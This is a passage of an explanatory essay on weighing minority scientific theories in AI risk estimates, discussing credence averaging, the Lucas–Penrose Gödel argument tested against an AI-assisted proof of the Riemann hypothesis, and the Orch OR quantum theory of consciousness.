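# How much weight AI risk analysis should give minority scientific theories with huge implications

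## What it means to give a theory weight

AI risk analysis is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and what might prevent it. Its estimates rest on scientific assumptions as well as data. For instance, analysts who write about machines that outthink people usually assume that computers can think. Few computer scientists would object. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson (2016) reported that the default answer even to that question among computer scientists and AI researchers is "obviously yes".

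Some scientists do object. A minority theory is a scientific theory that a small share of the relevant experts accept, whether or not later work shows it to be right. Most minority theories have no bearing on AI, but a few would change the risk estimates a great deal if they were true:

- If human thought is non-computable, meaning that no computer program could carry it out however much time and memory it had, then software can never match the whole of human intelligence, and the risk that people lose control of AI systems falls.
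- If consciousness depends on quantum events inside neurons, as Hameroff and Penrose (2014) proposed, then ordinary digital computers probably feel nothing, and the risk of harm to AI systems themselves falls.
- If AI ability can jump far above its earlier trend in a very short time (a discontinuous takeoff), then events may outrun any human response, and the risk of losing control rises.

Whether a theory is reassuring depends on the harm in question. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) write in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that people who wrongly treated a machine as conscious might divert resources to it, or grant it rights that forbid the intrusive monitoring and deceptive tests that help keep it safe. The quantum theory makes cruelty to machines less likely, but it also makes it more likely that concern for them is a mistake that could lead to these harms.

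### Three senses of "weight"

Giving a theory more weight can mean assigning it a higher probability, letting it change the risk estimate more, or letting it have more influence on what people do and which research they fund.

Credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim being true, and a bet can reveal it. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) describes a bet with a fellow physicist, Renato Renner, on whether physics will go beyond the standard quantum account of measurement by 2040. Renner stakes 100 cases of wine against Kent's one. If each cares only about the expected number of cases, Kent should take the bet at any credence above 1 in 101 that it will, and Renner at any credence below that.

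A credence also differs from the share of experts who accept a theory. If one expert in twenty accepts it, the other nineteen might think it absurd or might each give it a 40% probability. An outsider who wants a single figure needs some method of pooling, or combining, the experts' probabilities.

A high credence in a theory need not change an estimate of AI risk. Kent gives 0.25 to the hypothesis that gravity is not quantum, but the impact he lists is a revolution in fundamental physics and doesn't mention AI. He gives 0.1 to the hypothesis that measurements beyond standard quantum theory are possible. He gives the further hypothesis, that such measurements would allow much more powerful computing, 0.04 in theory and 0.01 in the medium term, and lists an "AI revolution" only for the 0.01. An analyst who used the 0.1 in an estimate of AI risk would overstate the theory's bearing on it tenfold.

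A theory can also affect a decision much more or less than it affects the estimate. Kent holds that even credences a thousand times smaller would justify paying for research on these questions because the impact would be so large, unless the familiar problem of tiny probabilities of enormous stakes forces a steep discount. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, makes a similar point about more everyday decisions. Enforcing a limit on acceptable risk may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas choosing which safeguards to build first may need only a rough sense of direction. Two risk models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, so the choice between models hardly matters for deciding which safeguard to build first.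 Near a limit, however, a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision. If a regulator halts any system with an estimated risk above 10%, a theory that lowers the estimate from 10.3% to 9.8% would allow the system to keep running.

### Averaging over two theories

The effect on the estimate is the part that arithmetic can settle. Let p0 be the baseline estimate, the risk an analyst arrives at while assuming the mainstream view. Let p1 be the conditional risk under the minority theory, that is, the probability of the harm on the assumption that the theory is true. If w is the credence in the minority theory, the mainstream view gets the remaining 1 − w. Averaging over theories means multiplying each theory's conditional risk by the credence in that theory and adding the results:

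P = (1 − w)·p0 + w·p1

The formula assumes that exactly one of the two theories is true. Dividing both sides by p0 gives the factor by which the minority theory changes the estimate:

P / p0 = (1 − w) + w·(p1 / p0)

For a completely reassuring theory p1 is 0 and the last term vanishes. The estimate then falls by the fraction w and no more, whatever the baseline was. For an alarming theory p1 is larger than p0, and when p0 is tiny the ratio p1/p0 can run into the thousands or millions. A credence of 5% produces very different results depending on where it lands:

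| Baseline (p0) | Risk if the theory is true (p1) | Averaged estimate (P) | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9.5% | 0.95 times |
| 10% | 90% | 14% | 1.4 times |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 0.95 in a million | 0.95 times |
| 1 in a million | 10% | about 0.5% | about 5,000 times |

The size of the baseline matters as much as the credence. If the baseline is 10% and a theory implies 90%, doubling the estimate takes a credence of 12.5% in the theory. If the baseline is one in a million and the theory implies 10%, a credence of about 1 in 100,000 is enough to double it.

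*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses a sum of the same form to account for argument failure, the possibility that a risk assessment's own theory, model or calculation is wrong. The paper notes that a correction that would only turn 10% into 10.001% can turn 0.001% into 0.002%. It also argues that doubt about the argument pushes an extremely low estimate up, because practically any other value is higher, though it concedes that doubt could just as well lower an arbitrary estimate as raise it.

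Ord and colleagues add that the same effect applies in reverse to extremely high estimates, which matters for AI because some people think catastrophe is nearly certain. If the baseline estimate is 99.9%, a 5% credence in a theory that rules out catastrophe lowers it to about 95%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then rises from 0.1% to about 5%, a fiftyfold increase. A theory on which machines can never match human thought should therefore interest someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe far more than someone who puts the risk at 10%.

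Most published estimates of AI risk are well away from both extremes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who took the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median was 10%, but thinks their answers likely echo published polls.) If the baseline is the researchers' median of 5%, giving 5% credence to a theory that implies no risk lowers the estimate to 4.75%, a shift much smaller than the disagreement among the researchers. Giving the same credence to a theory that implies a 90% risk raises the estimate to 9.25%,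 which is nearly double the baseline and harder to ignore.

Survey answers are hard to use as baselines, however, because a baseline estimate assumes the mainstream view and respondents were not told to assume it. A researcher who answered 5% may already have lowered the figure for the chance that machines cannot think, or raised it for the chance of a sudden jump in ability. If so, applying the formula to that answer counts the minority theory twice.

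A conditional risk of exactly 0 is also not very realistic. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can adequately model a system as complex as a human being. They do not dispute that large language models are workable partial models, and a partial model might still help someone make a pathogen. Their theory, if true, would remove much of the risk of losing control to superior machines but leave the risk of misuse about the same. Similarly, a theory that denies consciousness to computers lowers the risk of harm to AI systems without eliminating it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) points to accounts on which a system could matter morally because of its desires or agency, even if it is not conscious.

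Consciousness has no mainstream theory to supply p0. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) counts hundreds of proposed theories and no consensus on any. To extend the formula, an analyst gives each theory its own credence, with the credences adding up to 1, and sums the products. The same paper calls this the only truly neutral approach tried so far, but critically likens it to the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of uncertain factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. The criticism has substance. When Chandaria and colleagues combined credences in theories with evidence about current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, and the choice of credences affected the result as much as the reading of the evidence did. They warn against treating that span as a measured range, but it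 helps show where the disagreement lies. Two people can agree on everything a language model does and still reach estimates at opposite ends of the span because they give the theories different credences.

### How evidence changes a credence

Because so much depends on w, it should change with the evidence. The standard method is Bayesian updating, which expresses the credence as odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false.

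Some physicists have proposed that quantum states collapse spontaneously, at a rate and scale that the theory doesn't specify. Kent recounts how experiments have steadily narrowed the range of possible values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist starts with a 5% credence in the theory, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks every value in the range is equally likely if the theory is true. Experiments then test four-fifths of the range and find nothing. The chance of that result was one in five if the theory is true and 100% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The odds become 1 to 95, and the credence drops to about 1%.

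People who agree on the likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions if they start from different probabilities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports this effect in estimates of machine consciousness. The model's baseline setting starts from an average probability of 16.7%, and its high setting starts from 90%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half would lower these to about 9% and 82%. In the model's actual results, the final probabilities depended heavily on the starting point, but the direction of the change and the ranking of systems generally did not.

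### Mechanisms, mere possibilities and manufactured doubt

A minority theory deserves a place in the sum if it has a worked-out mechanism, one that explains how its effects come about in enough detail for someone to estimate p1 and to name observations that would count against it. Not every departure from the mainstream has one. A mechanism doesn't make a theory probable, but it allows evidence to count for or against it. The collapse models have a mechanism, which is why experiments could count against them and why Kent, who once thought them the most promising idea of their kind, now considers them very likely wrong.

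A mere possibility has no such account behind it; at most, nothing known rules it out. Ord and colleagues discuss the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can rule this out, but nobody can describe how it would happen either, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. The two possibilities cancel, so people can ignore both when making decisions. A theorist can also build a model with enough special clauses to predict, after the fact, exactly the history that occurred. Kent gives such models essentially no credence, because specifying them takes nearly as much information as the history they are supposed to explain. Simple rules with few adjustable numbers deserve some credence, and they can be tested.

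Manufactured doubt is doubt that an interested party produces to delay action, as cigarette companies did over smoking and cancer. It can look like a minority theory, with named scientists and published papers, but its mere existence should carry little weight. A company with a lot of money at stake will pay for dissent whether its product is harmful or harmless. The dissent is about equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Often the dissent is only a list of complaints about the mainstream theory, with no rival theory from which the analyst could work out p1. But if independent laboratories reproduce a result from a company's laboratory, that result has its own likelihood ratio, and the analyst has to use it regardless of who funded the original work.

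## The theory that human thought cannot be computed

The best-known argument that no computer program could do everything a human mind does comes from mathematical logic. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He and Hameroff later proposed Orch OR as that process. If the argument works, there is a permanent limit on what software can do, but this doesn't settle whether the limit would make software any safer.

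### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a computer can check whether a proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements of arithmetic.

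Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that a statement about numbers could double as a statement about proofs. This makes it possible to write, for any such system F, a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F did prove G(F), the proof could be checked within F, so F would also prove that G(F) has a proof. That contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

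Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about minds:

1. A computer has a finite stock of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and covers arithmetic, the computer cannot produce G(F).
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
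4. The mathematician can therefore do something the computer cannot, and no computer is a complete model of the mind.

An obvious response is to give the computer G(F) as a new axiom. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine, with a new sentence that it cannot prove. A rule for adding such sentences forever doesn't help, because the rule becomes part of the machine and there is still another sentence it cannot prove. Alan Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all of them at once. Lucas thought this was beside the point. He argued that anyone who holds that the mind is a machine has to name one definite machine that can do everything a mind can, and that every candidate fails at something. He admitted that what the machine couldn't do was "niggling" and even trivial, but he needed it only to show that minds and machines differ.

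Penrose preferred a version, due to Turing, about computations that never stop. Number all the programs, and write C_q(n) for program q running on the number n. Suppose that mathematicians' methods for showing that a computation never stops amount to a program A, which takes q and n and stops only when it has established that C_q(n) runs forever. Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on one number, so it is itself somewhere on the list, say as program k, and A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n). Setting n equal to k gives:

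A(k, k) = C_k(k)

If A(k, k) stopped, that would indicate that C_k(k) runs forever. But the two are the same computation, so C_k(k) would also have stopped, and A would be wrong. If A is sound, meaning that it never makes this kind of mistake, then C_k(k) does run forever. Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore know that C_k(k) runs forever, which A cannot establish. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find out mathematical truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, listed many technical slips in the account of the logic but thought that correcting them would not change Penrose's case.

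### What the mathematician would have to know

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) points out that F can prove that too. The mathematician can establish more than the machine only by also knowing that F is consistent, and a second theorem of Gödel's shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

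It seems possible to know that a short list of axioms about whole numbers is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything a mathematician can prove, and it might be as complicated as a brain. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) shows that consistency can be hard to establish even for a simple system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. That system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 the hypothesis had been neither proved nor disproved.

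Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas, which was that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind could ever solve (or both). He believed that the mind was not a machine, but he didn't think he had proved it. Koellner wrote out the assumptions behind the early versions of the argument as a formal theory. He reported that two other logicians, William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, had shown that the theory allows an idealised mathematician to be a computer program, and even to know that it is one. The theory rules out only that the mathematician could know *which* program it is. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had proved the mind is not a machine had proved only this weaker result.

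Lucas and Penrose both defended the assumption that human reasoning is consistent. Lucas argued that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. An inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people who notice a contradiction try to remove it, so he considered their inconsistencies mistakes rather than settled policy. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, likewise held that mathematicians' errors are correctable, and that what matters is the ideal standard they use to correct them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam accepted that mathematicians correct themselves. But he observed in his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995) that a program simulating them would also have to revise its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs of that kind.

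Putnam's main complaint was that Penrose had overlooked a simple possibility. Mathematicians might know that every rule they consciously use is sound, while the program that generates those rules is as long as the New York telephone directory. People could write the program down and still be unable to tell whether all its proofs would be correct. Penrose had argued that mathematicians would never rely on a rule whose soundness they could not see, which is plausible for a short rule but much less so for a program that long. Chalmers added that a neural network doesn't divide into axioms and rules that someone could inspect one at a time.

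Penrose responded by asking where such a program could have come from. He argued that our ancestors faced no selection pressure for an algorithm for advanced mathematics, and that if engineers produced one by machine learning, they could use their knowledge of the learning procedure to construct the corresponding formal system. But engineers can know the learning procedure without knowing that the resulting program is sound. The developers of current language models know their training procedures in detail but cannot vouch for all of the models' output.

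*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which does not require anyone to inspect the program. A mathematician supposes that F captures all of his or her reasoning. Because the mathematician trusts that reasoning, the supposition implies that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the supposition itself. G(F′) must then be true. The mathematician has derived G(F′) from the supposition, so F′ should be able to prove it too, but F′ cannot prove G(F′). The supposition must therefore be false.

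Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier ones and traced the problem to the mathematician's trust in their own reasoning. Gödel's method can also produce a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". A reasoner who believed H would be aware of believing it, and so would hold contradictory beliefs. A reasoner who is certain of being consistent can follow these steps and conclude "I do not believe H". But that conclusion is H, so the reasoner now believes H and holds contradictory beliefs. Because the derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a computer, Chalmers concluded that the assumption to give up is the certainty about one's own soundness, which a non-computable mind could not have either.

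Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the certainty covers only statements that some computation never stops, because H is not a statement of that kind. Later logicians have not found that this rescues the argument. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) built a formal system that can express the argument and found it invalid there. The same system can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's either-or. *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. Penrose has continued to defend it, including at a 2006 conference for Gödel's centenary and in a chapter published in 2011.

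Putnam wrote that all experts in mathematical logic had long rejected the Lucas argument as fallacious. But Gödel believed its conclusion, that human thought cannot be computed. Feferman also found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, though he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view. A bad argument for a theory should leave the theory's credence unchanged. An analyst who assumes that every logician who rejects the argument also rejects the theory will set the credence too low.

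### Performance and understanding

People who say that human thought cannot be computed may mean that machines cannot match what human mathematicians, and perhaps human thinkers in general, can do (the performance version). Or they may mean only that machines lack understanding or consciousness, however well they perform (the understanding version). Chalmers separated the underlying questions of what it takes to simulate the brain's physical action and what it takes to produce awareness. Penrose thinks computation is not enough for either, but someone could consistently hold that a computer can simulate everything the brain does without being aware of anything.

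Only the performance version of the theory is relevant to the risk that people lose control of AI. A program that can find a flaw in a bank's software is just as dangerous to the bank whether or not the program understands what a bank is.

Penrose stated the performance version in a form that others can test. In the 1996 reply he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the kind he had invented for a character in his book. He also thought that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer without genuine understanding, at least in most cases. Feferman made a related claim about mathematicians, who find proofs through a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and inspiration. He thought machines could not share the understanding this takes. A finished proof, in his view, could be checked mechanically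 "in principle, but not in practice".

Lucas committed himself to much less. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no machine can have the same cognitive abilities as humans. But a machine could lack one human ability and be far better at all the others. Lucas himself wrote that machines might outdo human minds in nearly all respects. He even allowed that a complicated enough machine might begin to have a mind of its own and answer the Gödel question correctly, though he would then no longer have called it a machine. His argument therefore shouldn't reassure a risk analyst, because people could lose control of a manufactured mind whatever philosophers called it.

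Even if the Gödel argument were valid, it would not establish a limit that matters for risk. The sentence a machine can't prove is a statement about its own system of proofs, and it is hard to think of a dangerous plan that depends on proving it. Feferman noted that all the mathematics used in science apparently fits into a formal system that logicians can reduce to the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. If that is right, the mathematics an AI would need to design a weapon is well within what a fixed formal system can prove.

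The remaining obstacle would be finding the proofs. A program could in principle list every possible proof until it reached the right one, but the search would be impractically long for any hard problem. If only human insight can shorten the search, machines are limited in a way that would make them less dangerous. This claim is about what machines can do in practice, and it has now been tested with AI systems.

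### The mathematics of 2026

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says an employee asked Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, called its zeros. In August, Claude raised the proportion of relevant zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but did not prove that all of them do. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who took the work as evidence that AI could do interesting research, not just solve the specific problems people gave it.

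Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered it "working with Claude" and reports that it is more than 250,000 pages long. Harrison Dupré adds that OpenAI had announced in September that one of its models helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

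Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have refereed a proof that long by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it the next day. They confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as it was already defined in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

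These results go against both halves of what Feferman wrote in 1995. Computers can now check very long proofs in practice, and one has helped to find such a proof. The results also settle Koellner's example. Mathematicians now know that arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis is consistent, because one program helped to find the proof and other programs checked it.

None of this refutes the Gödel argument. Sutherland's checks show that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it is a derivation inside one fixed formal system, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that a machine could produce such a derivation. If Lean's system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that cannot be proved in it, however many other theorems are proved there. A machine that handled its own Gödel sentence correctly would not refute the argument either, since Lucas had said that any such thing would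 not count as a machine. But if nothing a computer does could count against the argument, then it implies nothing about what computers will do, and it gives an analyst no reason to lower an estimate of AI capability.

A defender of the performance version can say that Alpöge supplied the insight and Claude did the labour. Outsiders can't easily judge how much each contributed. The proof would be better evidence if Claude had worked alone, but it still goes far beyond the limit Penrose and Feferman had in mind. The August result is harder to explain this way, because the member of staff had asked for the hypothesis itself and the improved bound came as a surprise.

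Another possible reply is that nobody understands the proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that this was still true two days after the proof's release. This fits the understanding version fairly well, since a correct proof seems to have appeared without anyone understanding all of it. But it counts against the performance version, because it suggests that producing the proof did not require that understanding.

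Penrose was wrong about dialogue, since millions of people now have fluent, intelligent-sounding exchanges with language models. He also predicted that questioning would eventually expose a computer. That prediction has not clearly failed, because it has no deadline and people still catch language models in errors that someone who understood the subject would be unlikely to make. But models that make these errors can still do advanced mathematics.

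A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this should matter to an analyst. Suppose the analyst began with a 5% credence in the performance version. Suppose also that they gave an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 a 2% chance if that version was true and a 20% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so the proof lowers the credence to about 0.5%. If the baseline risk is 10% and the performance version would reduce it to zero, the averaged estimate rises from 9.5% to 9.95%. Credence in the understanding version hardly changes, because that version never implied that machines would fail to find the proof.

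### Finding the prediction that links theory to risk

Before any minority theory goes into the average, it is worth making the same check of which observable prediction links the theory to the harm and whether anyone has tested it. For the theory that human thought cannot be computed, the link has to be an ability that the harm requires and that machines could not have if the theory were true. If the theory's defenders can't name one, the theory may still be true, but the risk conditional on it equals the baseline, so the credence it gets does not change the average. If they name one and machines turn out to have it, that link no longer holds, even if some other form of the theory is right.

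When machines have not yet shown the ability in question, the theory stays in the estimate and the analyst knows what to watch for. Defenders of Penrose might name the ability to come up with new axioms that mathematicians learn to trust, which is closer to the subject of the Gödel argument than proving theorems from old ones. That would be a fair test of the theory but a poor guide to danger if Feferman is right that science needs very little beyond ordinary arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue on quite different grounds that artificial general intelligence is impossible, face the same question about which dangerous tasks their partial models will never be able to do.

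The version about understanding does not identify any ability that AI would lack, so it does not affect estimates of what AI can do or whether people will keep control of it. It still matters for the risk of harm to AI systems themselves, but a proof in Lean is not evidence for or against that risk.

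## The theory that consciousness depends on quantum physics

Penrose developed Orch OR (orchestrated objective reduction) with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona. The theory locates consciousness in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 24 nanometres wide that act as scaffolding and transport tracks inside cells. Someone who rejects the Gödel argument can still accept Orch OR, because the theory's claims about physics and biology don't depend on that argument. Experiments can test some of these claims.

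### From superposition to experience

A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more positions at once. Nobody ever sees a chair in two places, and Penrose thinks gravity is the reason. Mass curves the spacetime around it, so a mass in two places would mean two differently curved spacetimes at once. Penrose argued that such a combination is unstable and collapses into one of the alternatives by itself, without any observer or measuring device. Its average lifetime is:

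t = ħ / E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. When more mass is displaced, E_G is larger and the collapse happens sooner.

Orch OR applies this formula to tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules:

1. A tubulin molecule enters a superposition of two shapes. Its atomic nuclei are displaced by only about the width of a nucleus, a few millionths of a nanometre.
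2. Tubulins within a neuron, and across many neurons, become entangled, so that they share a single quantum state.
3. Ordinary processes in the cell, such as signals at synapses and waves of calcium, tune this state without collapsing it. This is the "orchestration" in the theory's name.
4. After the time t the state collapses. The collapse is a moment of experience, and it influences how the neurons fire.

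The original numbers came from a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second that researchers associate with consciousness. One collapse per cycle makes t 25 milliseconds. As McQueen (2023) explains in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, Hameroff and Penrose worked backwards from this time to E_G and found that about 20 billion tubulins had to take part. That would require about 20,000 neurons if one in a thousand of each neuron's tubulins is involved.

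Because E_G grows with the number of tubulins, a faster collapse needs more of them. Hameroff and Penrose have more recently considered much shorter times. For a collapse after 10⁻⁷ seconds, *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives a figure of 10¹⁵ tubulins, about one in ten thousand of all those in the brain. The superposition then has to survive for far less time but include 50,000 times as many tubulins. The theory must also explain how ten million collapses a second combine into experiences that last for tenths of a second. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that oscillations of slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two nearly matched musical notes do.

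The link between collapse and conscious experience is a postulate. Collapses would also happen outside brains, wherever a superposition grew large enough. In *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025) compare the isolated collapses outside brains to musicians tuning their instruments separately, and the collapses in a brain to music. They are sympathetic to the theory but concede that nobody has shown that microtubules in different neurons are entangled.

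The idea is attractive partly because it might explain why experience is unified. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that an entangled state, unlike a billion neurons firing separately, is physically one thing, and so better matches a single experience that includes both sights and sounds. Ma and Wang think Orch OR has done more on this question than other quantum theories of consciousness, but they point out that it has no rule for working out which collapse would feel like seeing red, or why any collapse should feel like anything.

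### How long a superposition could last

Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. The brain is warm and wet, and its molecules collide constantly. If decoherence happens before t has passed, gravity cannot cause the collapse that Orch OR requires.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly this would happen. He considered a kink, a boundary in a microtubule's electrical polarisation that travels along the tube and carries about a thousand units of charge. He supposed that the kink was in two places at once, further apart than the tube is wide, and calculated how soon the electrical pull of a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition. In slightly simplified form, the lifetime is:

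τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

The ion has mass m and is a distance a away, T is the temperature, N is the number of charges in the superposition, and s is the distance between its two positions. The other symbols are constants of nature. The result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system by a margin of more than ten orders of magnitude. He added that even a well-isolated quantum process would have to interact with neurons to produce conscious perceptions, which would destroy the superposition.

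In 2002 Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed a theory nobody held. Orch OR puts the shape of each tubulin in superposition, not the position of a kink. They therefore reduced s from 24 nanometres to the size of an atomic nucleus, about seven orders of magnitude smaller. They also treated tubulin as an electric dipole, since nearby ions cancel most of its net charge, and accounted for water weakening electrical forces. These changes raised the calculated lifetime to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. If a gel of the protein actin also shielded bundles of microtubules, the lifetime could reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, about what the 25-millisecond version of the theory needs.

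Ma and Wang wrongly give the reply's result as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. This error is serious because it would mean that Tegmark's critics had found a lifetime a thousand times *shorter* than his. They also say that Tegmark used a separation of 10⁻¹⁸ metres, but he used more than 24 nanometres.

The reply shows that 10⁻¹³ seconds is not an estimate for Orch OR, but its own figure is also doubtful. Hagan and colleagues object that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures under Tegmark's formula, contrary to experiments. Their revised formula has the same temperature dependence, so the objection applies equally to their result. They also used the dipole of a single tubulin, although the theory needs billions of tubulins in one entangled state. Tegmark's formula divides by the number of charges involved, so more charges mean a shorter time, and large entangled states generally decohere faster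 than small ones unless something protects them.

Defenders of the theory think metabolism might protect quantum states in the brain. A laser's light stays coherent at room temperature because a power source keeps pumping energy in, and living cells also have a constant supply of energy. Wiest objects that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, which organisms reach only after death. But he also reports that in a later model with energy pumping, the brain was too cold to support functional quantum states, though the model represented microtubules as one-dimensional chains instead of tubes.

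Directly measuring decoherence times in intact microtubules would be better than any of these calculations. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, argues that this must come before any claim about what quantum effects do there.

### Light and energy in microtubules

Researchers have measured how microtubules respond to light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) describes two of these experiments. Kalra and colleagues added a dye that absorbs energy from excited tryptophan, and used the resulting loss of light to work out how far the energy travels along a microtubule. It travelled 6.64 nanometres, about the length of one tubulin unit and considerably further than the standard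 theory of energy hopping between molecules predicts. Babcock and colleagues measured the fraction of absorbed light that is re-emitted, and found 12.4% for isolated tryptophan and between 15.7% and 19.5% for microtubules. They attributed the higher fraction in microtubules to many tryptophans emitting together as a single quantum system.

Two anaesthetics, isoflurane and etomidate, shortened the distance the energy travelled. Orch OR predicted this, because in the theory anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules. But a drug that lodges inside a protein could also change the energy's path for ordinary chemical reasons. According to Echternach, two recent reviews of the field leave open whether the optical results need a quantum explanation.

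The quantum effects reported in microtubules, even if real, are some way from what Orch OR requires. Roeloffs and Tuszynski put the lifetime of the excited states at up to 5 nanoseconds, which is a twentieth of the 10⁻⁷ seconds in the faster version of the theory and five million times shorter than the 25 milliseconds in the slower one. The excitations also mainly involve electrons, which have very little mass, whereas Penrose's formula depends on displaced mass and therefore on nuclei. Most of the measurements come from microtubules outside living brains. These results make it harder to say that quantum effects are impossible in warm protein, but nobody has yet seen the kind of superposition that the theory says collapses.

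### Looking for the collapse underground

Gravity's role can be tested separately from the biology. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at essentially the same lifetime formula before Penrose, and he also proposed an equation for how the collapse unfolds, which Penrose has never done. In his equation, collapse continually jostles every particle at random. Charged particles emit radiation when jostled, so ordinary matter should give off very faint radiation.

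Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this glow with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where the rock overhead cuts cosmic rays by a factor of almost a million. In about 62 days they counted 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with the 506 they had expected from known sources of radioactivity.

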